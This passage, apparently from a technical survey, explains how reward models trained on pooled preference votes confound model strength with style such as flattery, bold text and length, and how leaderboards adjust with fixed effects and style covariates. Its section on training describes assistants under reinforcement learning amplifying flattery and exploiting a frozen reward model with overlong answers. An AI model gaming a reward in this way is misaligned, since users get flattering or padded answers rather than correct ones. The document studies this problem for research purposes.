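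| Latent sufficiency | Some set of features captures everything that affects the judge's reward | The features that the reward model has learned leave out correctness |
| Latent positivity | Every combination of those features has some chance of occurring | Flattering answers are always correct and plain ones always wrong |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use "confounding" for the second condition, which concerns the judges. In their example, a medical expert asks specialised questions, receives technical answers and also likes technical answers. Between-model confounding is mostly a problem with the other three conditions.

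They tested the last condition on UltraFeedback's answers, using its ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a judge whose score was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on its choices without showing them the ratings. When the two ratings had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, a reward model was right on 67.8% of new pairs with the same correlation but on only 59.7% of pairs where the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

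Every feature in this experiment mattered to the judge, and the labels did not depend on the source model. The only problem was that the reward models had too few examples in which the two qualities diverged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that unlimited data would solve this problem, because every combination occurred. More data would not help if the labels depended on the source model, or if the reward model could not detect what the judges valued.

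The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that data from several environments can make up for weaker assumptions. Source models could be these environments if some were competent and plain while others were incompetent and flattering.

### What training does with the reward

The training objective described earlier has a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model. Under this objective, the ideal trained assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward. If the reference model is the weak model, the reward is log(q_S/q_W) and β is 1, the result is exactly q_S. Ideal training then turns the weak model into the strong one, with both its competence and its habits. This case is the strongest support for the objection that source detection is harmless.

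With a smaller β, the assistant overshoots. The table continues the example in which correctness is worth 1.39 points and flattery 2.23, and adds some hard questions, which the weak model gets right only 1% of the time. The bonus for correctness is assumed to be the same on these questions.

| Share of the assistant's answers | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 20% | 70% | 96% |
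| Correct, ordinary questions | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Correct, hard questions | 1% | 4% | 14% |

At β = 0.5 the assistant flatters far more than the strong model it learned from, and it still gets most hard questions wrong. Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more common if the assistant sometimes writes it. Almost any assistant can add a compliment or bold text to any answer, but it may need hundreds of attempts to solve a hard problem once, so training is likely to increase compliments and bold text first. The table also relies on the optimistic assumption that the reward model recognises correct answers. If it doesn't, only the first row changes.

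In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained assistants against a reward of this kind. They used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above those of a smaller student model, with no judge involved. When they froze this reward model and trained the student against it, the student's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) after about 300 steps. GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set, so the student wasn't copying its teacher but had moved to a kind of answer that the reward model had never learned to score.

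The method worked much better when Ye and colleagues kept retraining the reward model on the student's latest answers. Once the student has picked up one of the teacher's habits, the reward model can no longer use that habit to tell their answers apart, so the reward for it fades. Reward models trained on a fixed set of preference data are not updated this way. GPT-4o's score for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7, and human annotators mostly preferred the students trained this way to the originals. The Qwen student's answers also grew from 322 to 439 tokens, so some of the gain may reflect the judges' preference for longer answers.

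Competition mathematics is a stricter test, since style doesn't help. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards with the same small student and the same teacher, GPT-5.2. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the retrained source detector raised the student's accuracy from 24.2% to 27.5%. When the teacher scored the student's answers instead, accuracy rose to 62.5%.

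The detector may have been unable to check the mathematics. The 2026 paper *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* suggests another explanation. It shows that a reward model can separate the teacher's answers from the student's without ranking the student's own answers against each other. The student then has little to learn from, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares the student's answers only with one another.

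Hong and colleagues got better results with a more exact version of the ratio. This method compares the student's word-by-word probabilities with those of a larger open model from the same family, in effect using the log of their ratio as the reward. It raised the student's average on four mathematics contests from 15.6% to 32.8%. The difference between two models can therefore teach real competence, at least when training has access to both models' probabilities and the ratio is updated as the student changes. A reward model fitted once to pooled preference data doesn't have access to those probabilities and isn't updated as the student changes.

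## Adjusting for the source model with fixed effects and style covariates

An analyst who knows which model wrote each answer can correct the pooled regression in the flattery example by giving each source model its own coefficient. Chatbot Arena and other leaderboards use this method for a different purpose.

### The regression and the flattery example

The starting point is the leaderboard version of the Bradley–Terry model:

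log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the source models that wrote answers A and B, which statisticians call fixed effects. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in reinforcement learning.) To estimate the strengths, the analyst creates one column per source model. For each comparison, the column for A's model gets +1, the column for B's model gets −1 and all others get 0. The analyst then runs a logistic regression of the outcomes on these columns, and has to set a zero point for the strengths, for instance by making them sum to zero.

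The next step adds measured features of the answers, known as style covariates:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ·(z_A − z_B)

If z_A holds the length of answer A and its number of bold phrases, γ holds one coefficient for each. Zilinskas and colleagues explain that when each model has its own coefficient, β, γ describes the associations that remain after accounting for stable differences between the models. A model that wins often and uses a lot of bold text gets a high β. The bold-text coefficient in γ depends on whether its answers do better or worse when they contain more bold text than is usual for that model.

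In the flattery example there are two models and one feature, so β can stand for the strong model's lead. The strong model won with log-odds of 1.1 when only its answer flattered, and with log-odds of 1.9 when only the weak model's answer did:

1.1 = β + γ

1.9 = β − γ

Adding the equations gives β = 1.5, and subtracting them gives γ = −0.4. These are the true values. The pooled regression's estimates were off by 1.2 log-odds.

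The second equation comes from only 60 of the 1,000 cross-model pairs, those in which only the weak model flatters. The weak model should win about 8 of them. If it won 11, the two equations would put γ at −0.20, and if it won 5, at −0.65. The 380 pairs in which both answers flatter or neither does, which were useless to the pooled regression, now help because they measure the strong model's lead directly. With all 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from −0.67 to −0.13. The 60 pairs still supply about a third of the information behind that estimate, though they are only 6% of the data. The more closely a habit is correlated with model strength, the fewer such pairs there are and the less certain the adjusted estimate becomes.

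### Leaderboards and audits

The same regression can be used by leaderboard builders, who want to estimate β without the influence of style, and by reward model auditors, who want to estimate γ without the influence of model strength. Leaderboard builders have to decide which features are merely style, because each feature added to the regression can lower the estimated strength of the models that use it. Auditors can accept an unfair ranking but need plenty of variation between answers by the same model.

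Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the regression in the second way in *DSArena*, and their results show that adjusting for the source model can uncover an association as well as shrink one. Users of their site compared complete data analyses by AI agents, in 2,038 votes across 12 language models. The analysis that consumed more tokens won 49.7% of the time, which suggests that users were indifferent to token use. But when the regression included a coefficient for each model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithmic token difference multiplied the odds of winning by 1.56. The likely reason is that some of the stronger models used fewer tokens, so their wins hid the association. The analysis with more words won 68.3% of the time, but the adjusted odds ratio for word count was only 1.28.

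An auditor can also fit γ with and without the model coefficients. The gap between the two estimates, 1.2 in the flattery example, indicates how much a reward model could pick up from differences between models. It would be natural to go further and put the coefficients into the reward model's training, using

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + β_A − β_B)

and dropping the β terms when scoring new answers. If r depends on only a few measured features, this is the same regression as before. If r is a large language model that can recognise the source from the text, it can absorb the strengths itself, and the data fit equally well whether the strong model's lead is in β or in r. The developer would have to restrict r in some way to keep the lead out of it.

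### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Length-controlled AlpacaEval was the forerunner of style adjustment on language-model leaderboards. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a language model judges a model's answers against those of a baseline model. In 2024 its developers added the difference in length between the two answers to a regression, to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

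Later that year, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* brought the idea to Chatbot Arena's votes. It added four features to the leaderboard regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Each enters as

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

and is then put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. AlpacaEval instead divides the difference by its standard deviation and takes the hyperbolic tangent, which treats these two pairs alike but levels off for very large differences.

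Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, or about 28% higher odds of winning per unit on the common scale. Lists, headers and bold text had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain lists. After controlling for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The two models that fell are smaller versions of other models. They may write much like the larger versions, in which case style would account for a larger share of the smaller models' wins.

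*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers as covariates. A Gemini model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length barely changed, at 0.238. The coefficient was +0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones, and close to zero for emojis. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking.

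Style control has been the default view of the leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The platform, now called Arena, released the code as an open-source package and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as its default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

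In May 2026 Arena added two covariates unrelated to style. Some of its votes now come from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena gave each bias its own coefficient so that neither would count towards any model's strength.

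Coefficients from one site are a poor guide to those from another. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people voted on the results in two rounds. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second. The list coefficients were 0.29 and 0.22, many times Chatbot Arena's 0.031. The estimates are imprecise because the rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes, but the interval for lists excludes Chatbot Arena's figure in both. Style control also changed the main result of the first round, cutting the lead of NVIDIA's own assistant over the best of the agents' models from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) to 1 point (1,095 to 1,094).

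### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar leaderboard inside its own chat application. Users occasionally see their current model's next answer beside one from a second model, with both names hidden. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a regression with a strength parameter for each model and covariates for differences in token count, Markdown elements (formatting such as headers and bold text) and loading time. Another term absorbs any advantage of the model the user was already talking to.

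The table shows how some ranks moved on the two leaderboards. Several models can share a rank when the votes don't separate them.

| Leaderboard | Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
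| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained from the Markdown control because its API didn't consistently return formatted text, and Scale AI used the output unchanged. A "source model" in such data is a model together with the settings and interface used to run it.

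### Other ways to handle model strength

A separate coefficient for every model works well when each model has many votes. Compar:IA's 137,113 votes, for example, give its 116 models about 2,400 appearances each. With fewer votes, analysts often use random intercepts. They treat the models' strengths as draws from a normal distribution and estimate its spread from the data. This pulls the estimated strengths of models with few votes towards the average.

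In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) adjusted for the source model in 12,249 comparisons between scientific answers by 23 models. They started with random intercepts for each model and each combination of model and question type, along with random slopes, which let the effect of a feature differ between model pairs or subjects. They then dropped the terms that did not improve the fit enough to justify keeping them. The resulting intercepts put the models in a similar order to the site's leaderboard (rank correlation 0.92).

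Random intercepts assume that a model's strength is unrelated to its average use of the features, and between-model confounding violates this assumption. When the regression pulls the strong model's lead towards zero, some of that lead ends up in γ. In the flattery example, if strengths have a standard deviation of 1 log-odds, the estimate of γ moves only from −0.40 to −0.39 with 1,000 pairs, but to about −0.26 with 50. Hou and colleagues had over 1,000 answers per model in that dataset, so the problem is probably minor there. Their second dataset has 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, so they left out the model intercepts. Their analysis of it therefore doesn't adjust for the models' relative strength or any confounding that results from it.

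The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a remedy in 1978, which is to add each group's average of the feature as a further input. For pairs of answers, this gives

log-odds that A beats B = u_A − u_B + γ(z_A − z_B) + δ(m_A − m_B)

where m_A is the average of the feature over all answers by A's source model, and u_A is a random intercept. The averages soak up the relation between strength and habit, so γ again describes differences within models. In the flattery example the averages differ by 0.5, so δ has to be 3.0 to account for the lead of 1.5. Adding γ gives 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6, the misleading slope that model averages alone produced earlier. A δ far from zero is thus a direct warning that pooling would distort the result. Mundlak's method suits data with many models and few votes for each, and it lets the analyst keep random effects for topics or annotators.

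Conditional likelihood gets rid of the strengths without estimating them. Suppose the same two models meet on two prompts and each wins once. Let d₁ and d₂ be the strong model's feature minus the weak model's on each prompt. The chance that the strong model's win came on the first prompt is

σ(γ(d₁ − d₂)).

The lead cancels out because it raises the strong model's chances equally on both prompts. If only the strong model flattered on the first prompt and only the weak model flattered on the second, the formula gives a probability of σ(−0.8), or 31%, that the strong model's single win came on the first prompt. The win more likely came on the second, where the strong model didn't flatter.

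Conditional likelihood helps when an analyst wants to allow a separate lead for every match-up or topic. Compar:IA's 116 models allow 6,670 match-ups, with about 21 votes each, and splitting those across the site's 18 or so topics would leave roughly one vote per group. Ordinary fixed effects exaggerate γ when groups are that small, and double it when each group has two comparisons. Conditional likelihood avoids this by cancelling out each group's lead, but it discards every group in which one model won all the comparisons. It also doesn't estimate model strengths, so it can't be used for a leaderboard. Developers can get the same cancellation by collecting both responses in each pair from the same model.

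### Where the adjustment fails

A regression with one coefficient per model assumes that a model's lead is the same on every kind of prompt. Suppose the strong model in the flattery example leads by 2.5 on half of the prompts, where it flatters in 90% of its answers, and by 0.5 on the other half, where it flatters in 50%. The weak model flatters in 20% everywhere. The numbers of flattering and plain answers are the same as before, and so is the judges' dislike of flattery. But the regression now estimates γ at about +0.1 instead of −0.4, because the strong model flatters more often on the prompts where it is further ahead. Fitting separate model strengths for the two kinds of prompt would recover the right value.

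Nobody knows in advance how to divide prompts into topics. Hou and colleagues let a model's strength vary by question type. Prompt-to-Leaderboard goes further and ranks models on individual prompts. Its data appear in a Stanford AIMS Lab catalogue.

The adjustment also fails in the case mentioned earlier, where the strong model always flatters and the weak one never does. Any β and γ that add up to 1.1 then fit perfectly. Software may still give an answer, because many programs apply a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. Sun and colleagues use one in their leaderboard to stabilize the estimated strengths of models with few votes or one-sided records. If such a penalty applied equally to both models' strengths and to flattery, it would put the effect of flattery at +0.37, a figure that reflects only the penalty.

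The problem is less obvious with more models. If one model never uses bold text and the others sometimes do, γ is estimated entirely from the others, and that one model's adjusted strength depends on the assumption that bold text would have helped it as much as it helped the others.

A leaderboard also needs enough comparisons linking its models. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups, no regression can determine the gap between them, and if only a few votes connect them, the estimated gap is very uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Chatbot Arena made its rankings unreliable by retiring models without notice. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that this happened to 205 of the 243 models in the study and that LMArena rejected the findings. Arena preserves old links by keeping votes that involve retired models, and it gives more weight to rare match-ups,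 but reweighting can't replace comparisons that never took place. An audit is less exposed to this problem because γ depends on differences within models, which can be measured in each group even if no votes connect it to the others.

Silent version changes are harder to notice. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned that the model behind the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" tended to change without notice. If a company replaces a model with a better and more flattering one under the same name, the regression gives both versions a single coefficient, so the confounding between them looks like an effect within one model. A separate coefficient for each period would fix this if the analyst knew the date of the change. Arena has sometimes handled updates this way. In July 2026 it restarted the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, counting only votes from July 1 onwards. Arena's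 policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also says that Arena will remove a model if the public release differs from the version that visitors tested.

### When length is part of quality

An answer may be longer because it contains more useful content. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can both improve and lengthen an answer, and acknowledged that style control does not account for this.

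Suppose judges don't care about length, and each useful point in an answer takes 50 words and raises the answer's log-odds of winning by 0.5. A regression that includes length but no measure of usefulness will give length a coefficient of 0.01 per word. If one model makes two more useful points per answer than another, style control will reduce its lead by 1.0 in log-odds, about 174 points on Arena's scale, even though that part of the lead came from useful content.

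The same coefficient also misleads an auditor because it is positive and adjusted for the source model, so it looks like a real preference for long answers. A reward model that learned it would give 50 words of padding as much reward as a useful point, an error that mixing source models did not cause.

The loading-time control on SEAL Showdown raises a similar problem. Scale AI found that users preferred slower answers and suggested that users see a wait as a sign of careful work, though it acknowledged that unmeasured confounders might also play a role. Models that reason at length before answering are slower, and reasoning improved the Claude models' results on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. Some of that drop may come from penalizing the reasoning that improved its answers.

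A length control also doesn't fully account for answers that are too short. After the first round of their experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own model. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then lengthened its model's median answer from 61 tokens to 508. With style control, its model went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind. The control assumes that a given relative difference in length has the same effect for every model and prompt, but expanding a reply of two or three sentences into a full explanation probably adds more value than a typical increase in length.

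Adding more covariates can make a coefficient harder to interpret. When Sun and colleagues entered each feature separately, alongside the model coefficients, reports with more pages had higher odds of winning, with an odds ratio of 1.31. When they entered all nine features together, the ratio fell to 0.73, with an interval that includes 1. The second ratio compares reports that have the same number of words, figures and tables but different numbers of pages, a comparison that has little practical use. If longer work produces more figures, controlling for figures also removes part of the effect of the longer work.

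Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no sign that the adjustment made them better measures of capability. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Arena does. But a reward model has to give each answer a single score, so its developer must decide how much of the credit for length to include.

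## What votes show before and after adjustment

Zilinskas and colleagues fitted their regression to the Compar:IA votes with and without a coefficient for each source model. Comparing the two fits shows how much between-model confounding there is in real votes.

### The Compar:IA votes

The analysis started with 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner. The site had chosen the two models at random for 72% of these votes, and users had chosen them for 19%. The other 8% came from a mode that pairs a large model with a small one. Dropping three models with fewer than 100 votes each left 116.

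In 11% of the conversations, users kept chatting after they had voted. Zilinskas and colleagues cut these later turns, so every measurement describes only text the voter could see. They measured 13 features of each answer. Five concern formatting (bold text, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji), one is length in tokens, and seven concern language, such as readability and sentence length. Their main measure of vocabulary variety is the proportion of different words in a 50-word stretch, averaged over the whole answer. This measure hardly depends on length, whereas the number of different words divided by total words falls as an answer gets longer. Some answers were too short for the language measures, so the regression with all 13 features uses 127,092 votes.

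The table shows how an answer's odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) change when it exceeds the other answer by one standard deviation of the difference. It also gives these changes in log-odds, which can be subtracted to calculate how much of each association disappears when the regression includes the source models.

| Feature | Win odds, source models ignored | Win odds, source models included | Log-odds, ignored | Log-odds, included | Share that disappears |
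|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% | 0.255 | 0.104 | 59% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% | 0.213 | 0.023 | 89% |
| Vocabulary variety | +32.3% | +16.8% | 0.280 | 0.155 | 45% |

More than half of the pooled association for bold text came from differences between models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win an otherwise even contest 56% of the time according to the pooled estimate, but 53% according to the adjusted one. The shares in the last column are probably slightly too low, because leaving model strength out of a regression on log-odds shrinks a coefficient even when there is no confounding, as the flattery example showed. This shrinkage offsets some of the inflation.

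Sentence length is the clearest case of confounding. Models that write longer sentences win more often, but among answers from the same model, longer sentences make no detectable difference. A reward model that learned the pooled association would reward long sentences even though voters are roughly indifferent to them. By contrast, the adjusted associations for bold text (95% interval 8.8% to 13.6%) and vocabulary variety (14.9% to 18.9%) are well above zero.

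Bold text also overlaps with other features, and omitting them inflates its coefficient about as much as omitting the source models does. When the regression includes the source models but no other features, bold text is associated with 27.0% higher win odds. Adding the other four formatting features lowers this to 19.0%, and adding length and language lowers it to 11.0%. The association for headers falls from 22.3% on their own to 6.8% in the full regression, and the association for lists falls from 16.8% to 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Length has an adjusted association of 8.3%.

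A reward model processes the whole answer, so it can probably separate bold text from length and lists at least as well as this regression can. But its input doesn't include which model wrote the answer. The closest match is therefore the regression with all 13 features and no source models, which puts bold text at +29.1%. A reward model that also detected good content would learn a smaller bonus for bold text.

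### Where the associations change

Zilinskas and colleagues also split the models into three tiers by their unadjusted rating and looked at votes between models in the same tier.

| Tier | Votes | Bold text | Lists | Headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 32,439 | +20.3% | +13.8% | +10.5% |
| Middle | 13,691 | +12.2% | +8.8% | +1.0% |
| Top | 15,928 | +13.5% | −5.4% | +13.7% |

The differences for bold text could be due to chance. Its coefficient has a margin of error of about three percentage points in the full set of votes, which suggests a margin of seven to ten points within a tier. The difference for lists is too large to be due to chance. Lists are associated with more wins among weak models but not among strong ones, so a reward model fitted to votes on weak models could overvalue lists when it scores a strong model's answers. However, the tiers come from the same votes as the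 associations, so voters' taste for formatting may have helped put some models in the top tier.

The association for bold text is also much weaker in longer conversations. In the full regression, it is 15.8% when the user votes after a single message and 3.1% after two or more. The association for headers falls from 8.6% to 3.5%. Those for length and vocabulary variety fall only slightly, from 10.9% to 7.7% and from 16.2% to 13.7%, and neither change is statistically significant. Only 11% of votes came after more than one message, but they disproportionately affect the overall estimate for bold text, probably because longer conversations allow larger differences in formatting.

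One explanation is that formatting helps voters navigate a first answer and matters less once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up question. Zilinskas and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or may have received different answers. Allowing the associations to vary by subject barely changed the pattern.

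The estimate for bold text was positive in all 14 subjects with enough votes, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government, though the intervals for three of the smaller subjects include zero. The estimate for code blocks depends much more on the task. Code blocks are associated with 13.1% higher win odds in coding requests and 6.1% lower odds in writing requests, but with almost no difference over all votes. The prompts were sorted into tasks by a rough keyword rule, so the task figures are only suggestive, but they show that a coefficient near zero can be an average of opposite preferences.

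Length matters mostly when answers are short. Among answers below the median of 691 tokens, an increase of one standard deviation in length is associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. A single coefficient for length therefore undervalues usefully expanding a very short answer and overvalues adding to a long one.

### Close match-ups on Chatbot Arena

An analyst can also reduce the confounding by using only contests between equally strong models. The pooled error is proportional to the stronger model's lead in the formula given earlier, so it should nearly vanish when the lead is small.

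In a February 2026 post on a personal blog, Liu (2026) analyzed the 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025, of which about 98,000 were usable. A regression on 11 style features, with no information about the source models, had an AUC of 0.656. It therefore ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the best predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure.

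Liu then sorted the votes by the gap between the two models' overall win rates. When the gap was large, style and win rate predicted the winner about equally well, with an AUC of around 0.73. When the win rates were within five percentage points, the AUC for style fell to 0.585, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Most of the apparent preference for longer answers therefore depended on which models were competing. Paragraph structure and bullet points mattered more in close contests.

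Style's AUC of 0.585 is too low to support Liu's conclusion that "formatting decides the winner" when models are evenly matched, because style ranks the win below the loss in more than 40% of cases. Liu also points out that style predicts close contests better than win rate does, at 0.585 against 0.53. That comparison favors style, because contests count as close when the models' win rates are similar.

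A bigger problem is that Liu measured strength from the same votes. A model's win rate already includes whatever it gains from its style. Suppose voters like long answers, and a wordy model and a brief one have the same win rate. The wordy model's content must then be worse, which hides part of the preference for length. With D as the difference between the models' average use of a feature and V as the variation within the models, matching on win rates shrinks a true coefficient γ to about

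γ × V / (D² + V).

With the values from the flattery example, this leaves 60% of the true coefficient, so the real effect of length in close contests could be larger than 0.14.

Win rates also depend on a model's opponents. Chatbot Arena has tended to match models of similar strength, so a strong model that mostly faces strong models can have the same win rate as a mediocre one that faces mediocre models. Some of the contests Liu counted as close may therefore have been uneven, which would leave some confounding in the estimate and could push it up. A regression with a coefficient for each model avoids both problems because it estimates strength and style together and accounts for opponents.

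### Length, citations and flattery in other data

The adjusted estimates for length differ greatly between datasets. Hou and colleagues, whose random-intercept regression the previous section described, took their main dataset from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged scientific answers with citations. Both models in a comparison worked from the same retrieved documents. Hou and colleagues then had four AI models judge the same pairs. Three are general-purpose, and the fourth, Skywork, was trained as a judge. The table gives the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, when one answer exceeds the other by one standard deviation. Parentheses mark estimates whose interval includes zero.

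| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of cited sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but contained fewer citations, and they showed no clear preference for length. The three general-purpose AI judges strongly favoured longer answers. Both groups judged the same answers, and every regression adjusted for which model wrote each answer, so differences between models are unlikely to explain this gap. A reward model trained on AI judges' labels may therefore favour length because the judges do, even if its developers remove all between-model confounding.

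In ResearchQA, their much smaller second dataset, Hou and colleagues found a very different result for length in the human votes than in SciArena. An answer was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win for each standard deviation of extra length. They suggest that differences in annotators and collection methods are likely reasons. Between-model confounding is another possibility, because the ResearchQA regression doesn't adjust for the two source models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them writes both longer and better answers, the regression attributes its lead to length. Hou and colleagues don't report SciArena estimates without the model terms, so the amount of confounding there is also unknown.

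In PRISM, by contrast, answer length remains the strongest predictor of ratings after adjustment. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from the first turns of PRISM conversations. They compared answers only within a conversation, which held the rater and prompt constant, and gave each of the 21 source models its own coefficient. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI" with ratings 2.14 points lower.

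PRISM's answers are short (the median is 57 words), so this fits the Compar:IA finding that length matters most among short answers. It also suggests that a reward for length learned from short answers shouldn't carry over to long reports.

Raters also differ in how much they value length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated that the weight on length averages 0.23 across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.17, when ratings are scaled to each rater's own spread. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of raters prefer shorter answers, and a reward model that gives each answer the same score for all raters can't represent that preference.

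Flattery shows almost no association with winning in these data. Liu's sycophancy score did not predict wins on Chatbot Arena (p = 0.72). That regression did not adjust for the source models, so a coefficient near zero doesn't prove that voters are indifferent. In the flattery example, a modest lead for the more flattering model was enough to hide the judges' dislike of flattery completely. In the PRISM analysis, which adjusted for the source model, phrases such as "great question" were associated with only 0.09 more rating points. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, who controlled for tone on Chatbot Arena, likewise found only a small advantage for very positive answers. These measures capture wording or tone, so they would miss an answer that simply agrees with a user's mistaken claim.

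Adjusting for the source doesn't always change an association. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had listeners compare six speech systems reading the same lines. Listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, and these associations were similar whether or not the regression included each system's strength. No system could win by saying something better, and speed and pauses evidently didn't track the systems' other advantages closely enough to change the associations much.

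### Whether adjustment reveals quality

If style control removed only a bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with tests of ability that don't involve votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on seven benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark and three versions of the Compar:IA ranking, where 1 means the same order.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all 13 features |
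|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
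| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and adjusting for everything lowered it on six. None of these changes is statistically clear, and the seven tests aren't independent because the benchmarks share many models. Still, there is no sign of the improvement expected if the adjustment removed only bias. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings rose slightly after adjusting for formatting, but that change isn't statistically clear either, and those rankings also reflect human preferences.

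The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out some of the models whose ranks changed most. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved two of these models, GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The new order may look more sensible to people who already expected GPT-5.3 to do well, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this impression isn't independent evidence.

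Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested the same idea on questions with known answers. On five benchmarks, they removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and had AI judges choose between pairs of free-form answers without seeing the solutions. They fitted Bradley–Terry rankings of 10 to 27 models per benchmark and compared them with rankings by accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as the judge, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, a set of factual questions on which the judge's own accuracy was only 4.9%, the Bradley–Terry ranking still put 80% of the model pairs in the right order.

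Controlling for length, headers, bold text, lists or a judge's preference for models from its own family barely changed these rankings. The largest improvement, on a single benchmark, was modest. These small effects are surprising because both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of the pairs, so correctness couldn't decide the choice. Rankings based on these pairs alone still agreed fairly well with accuracy.

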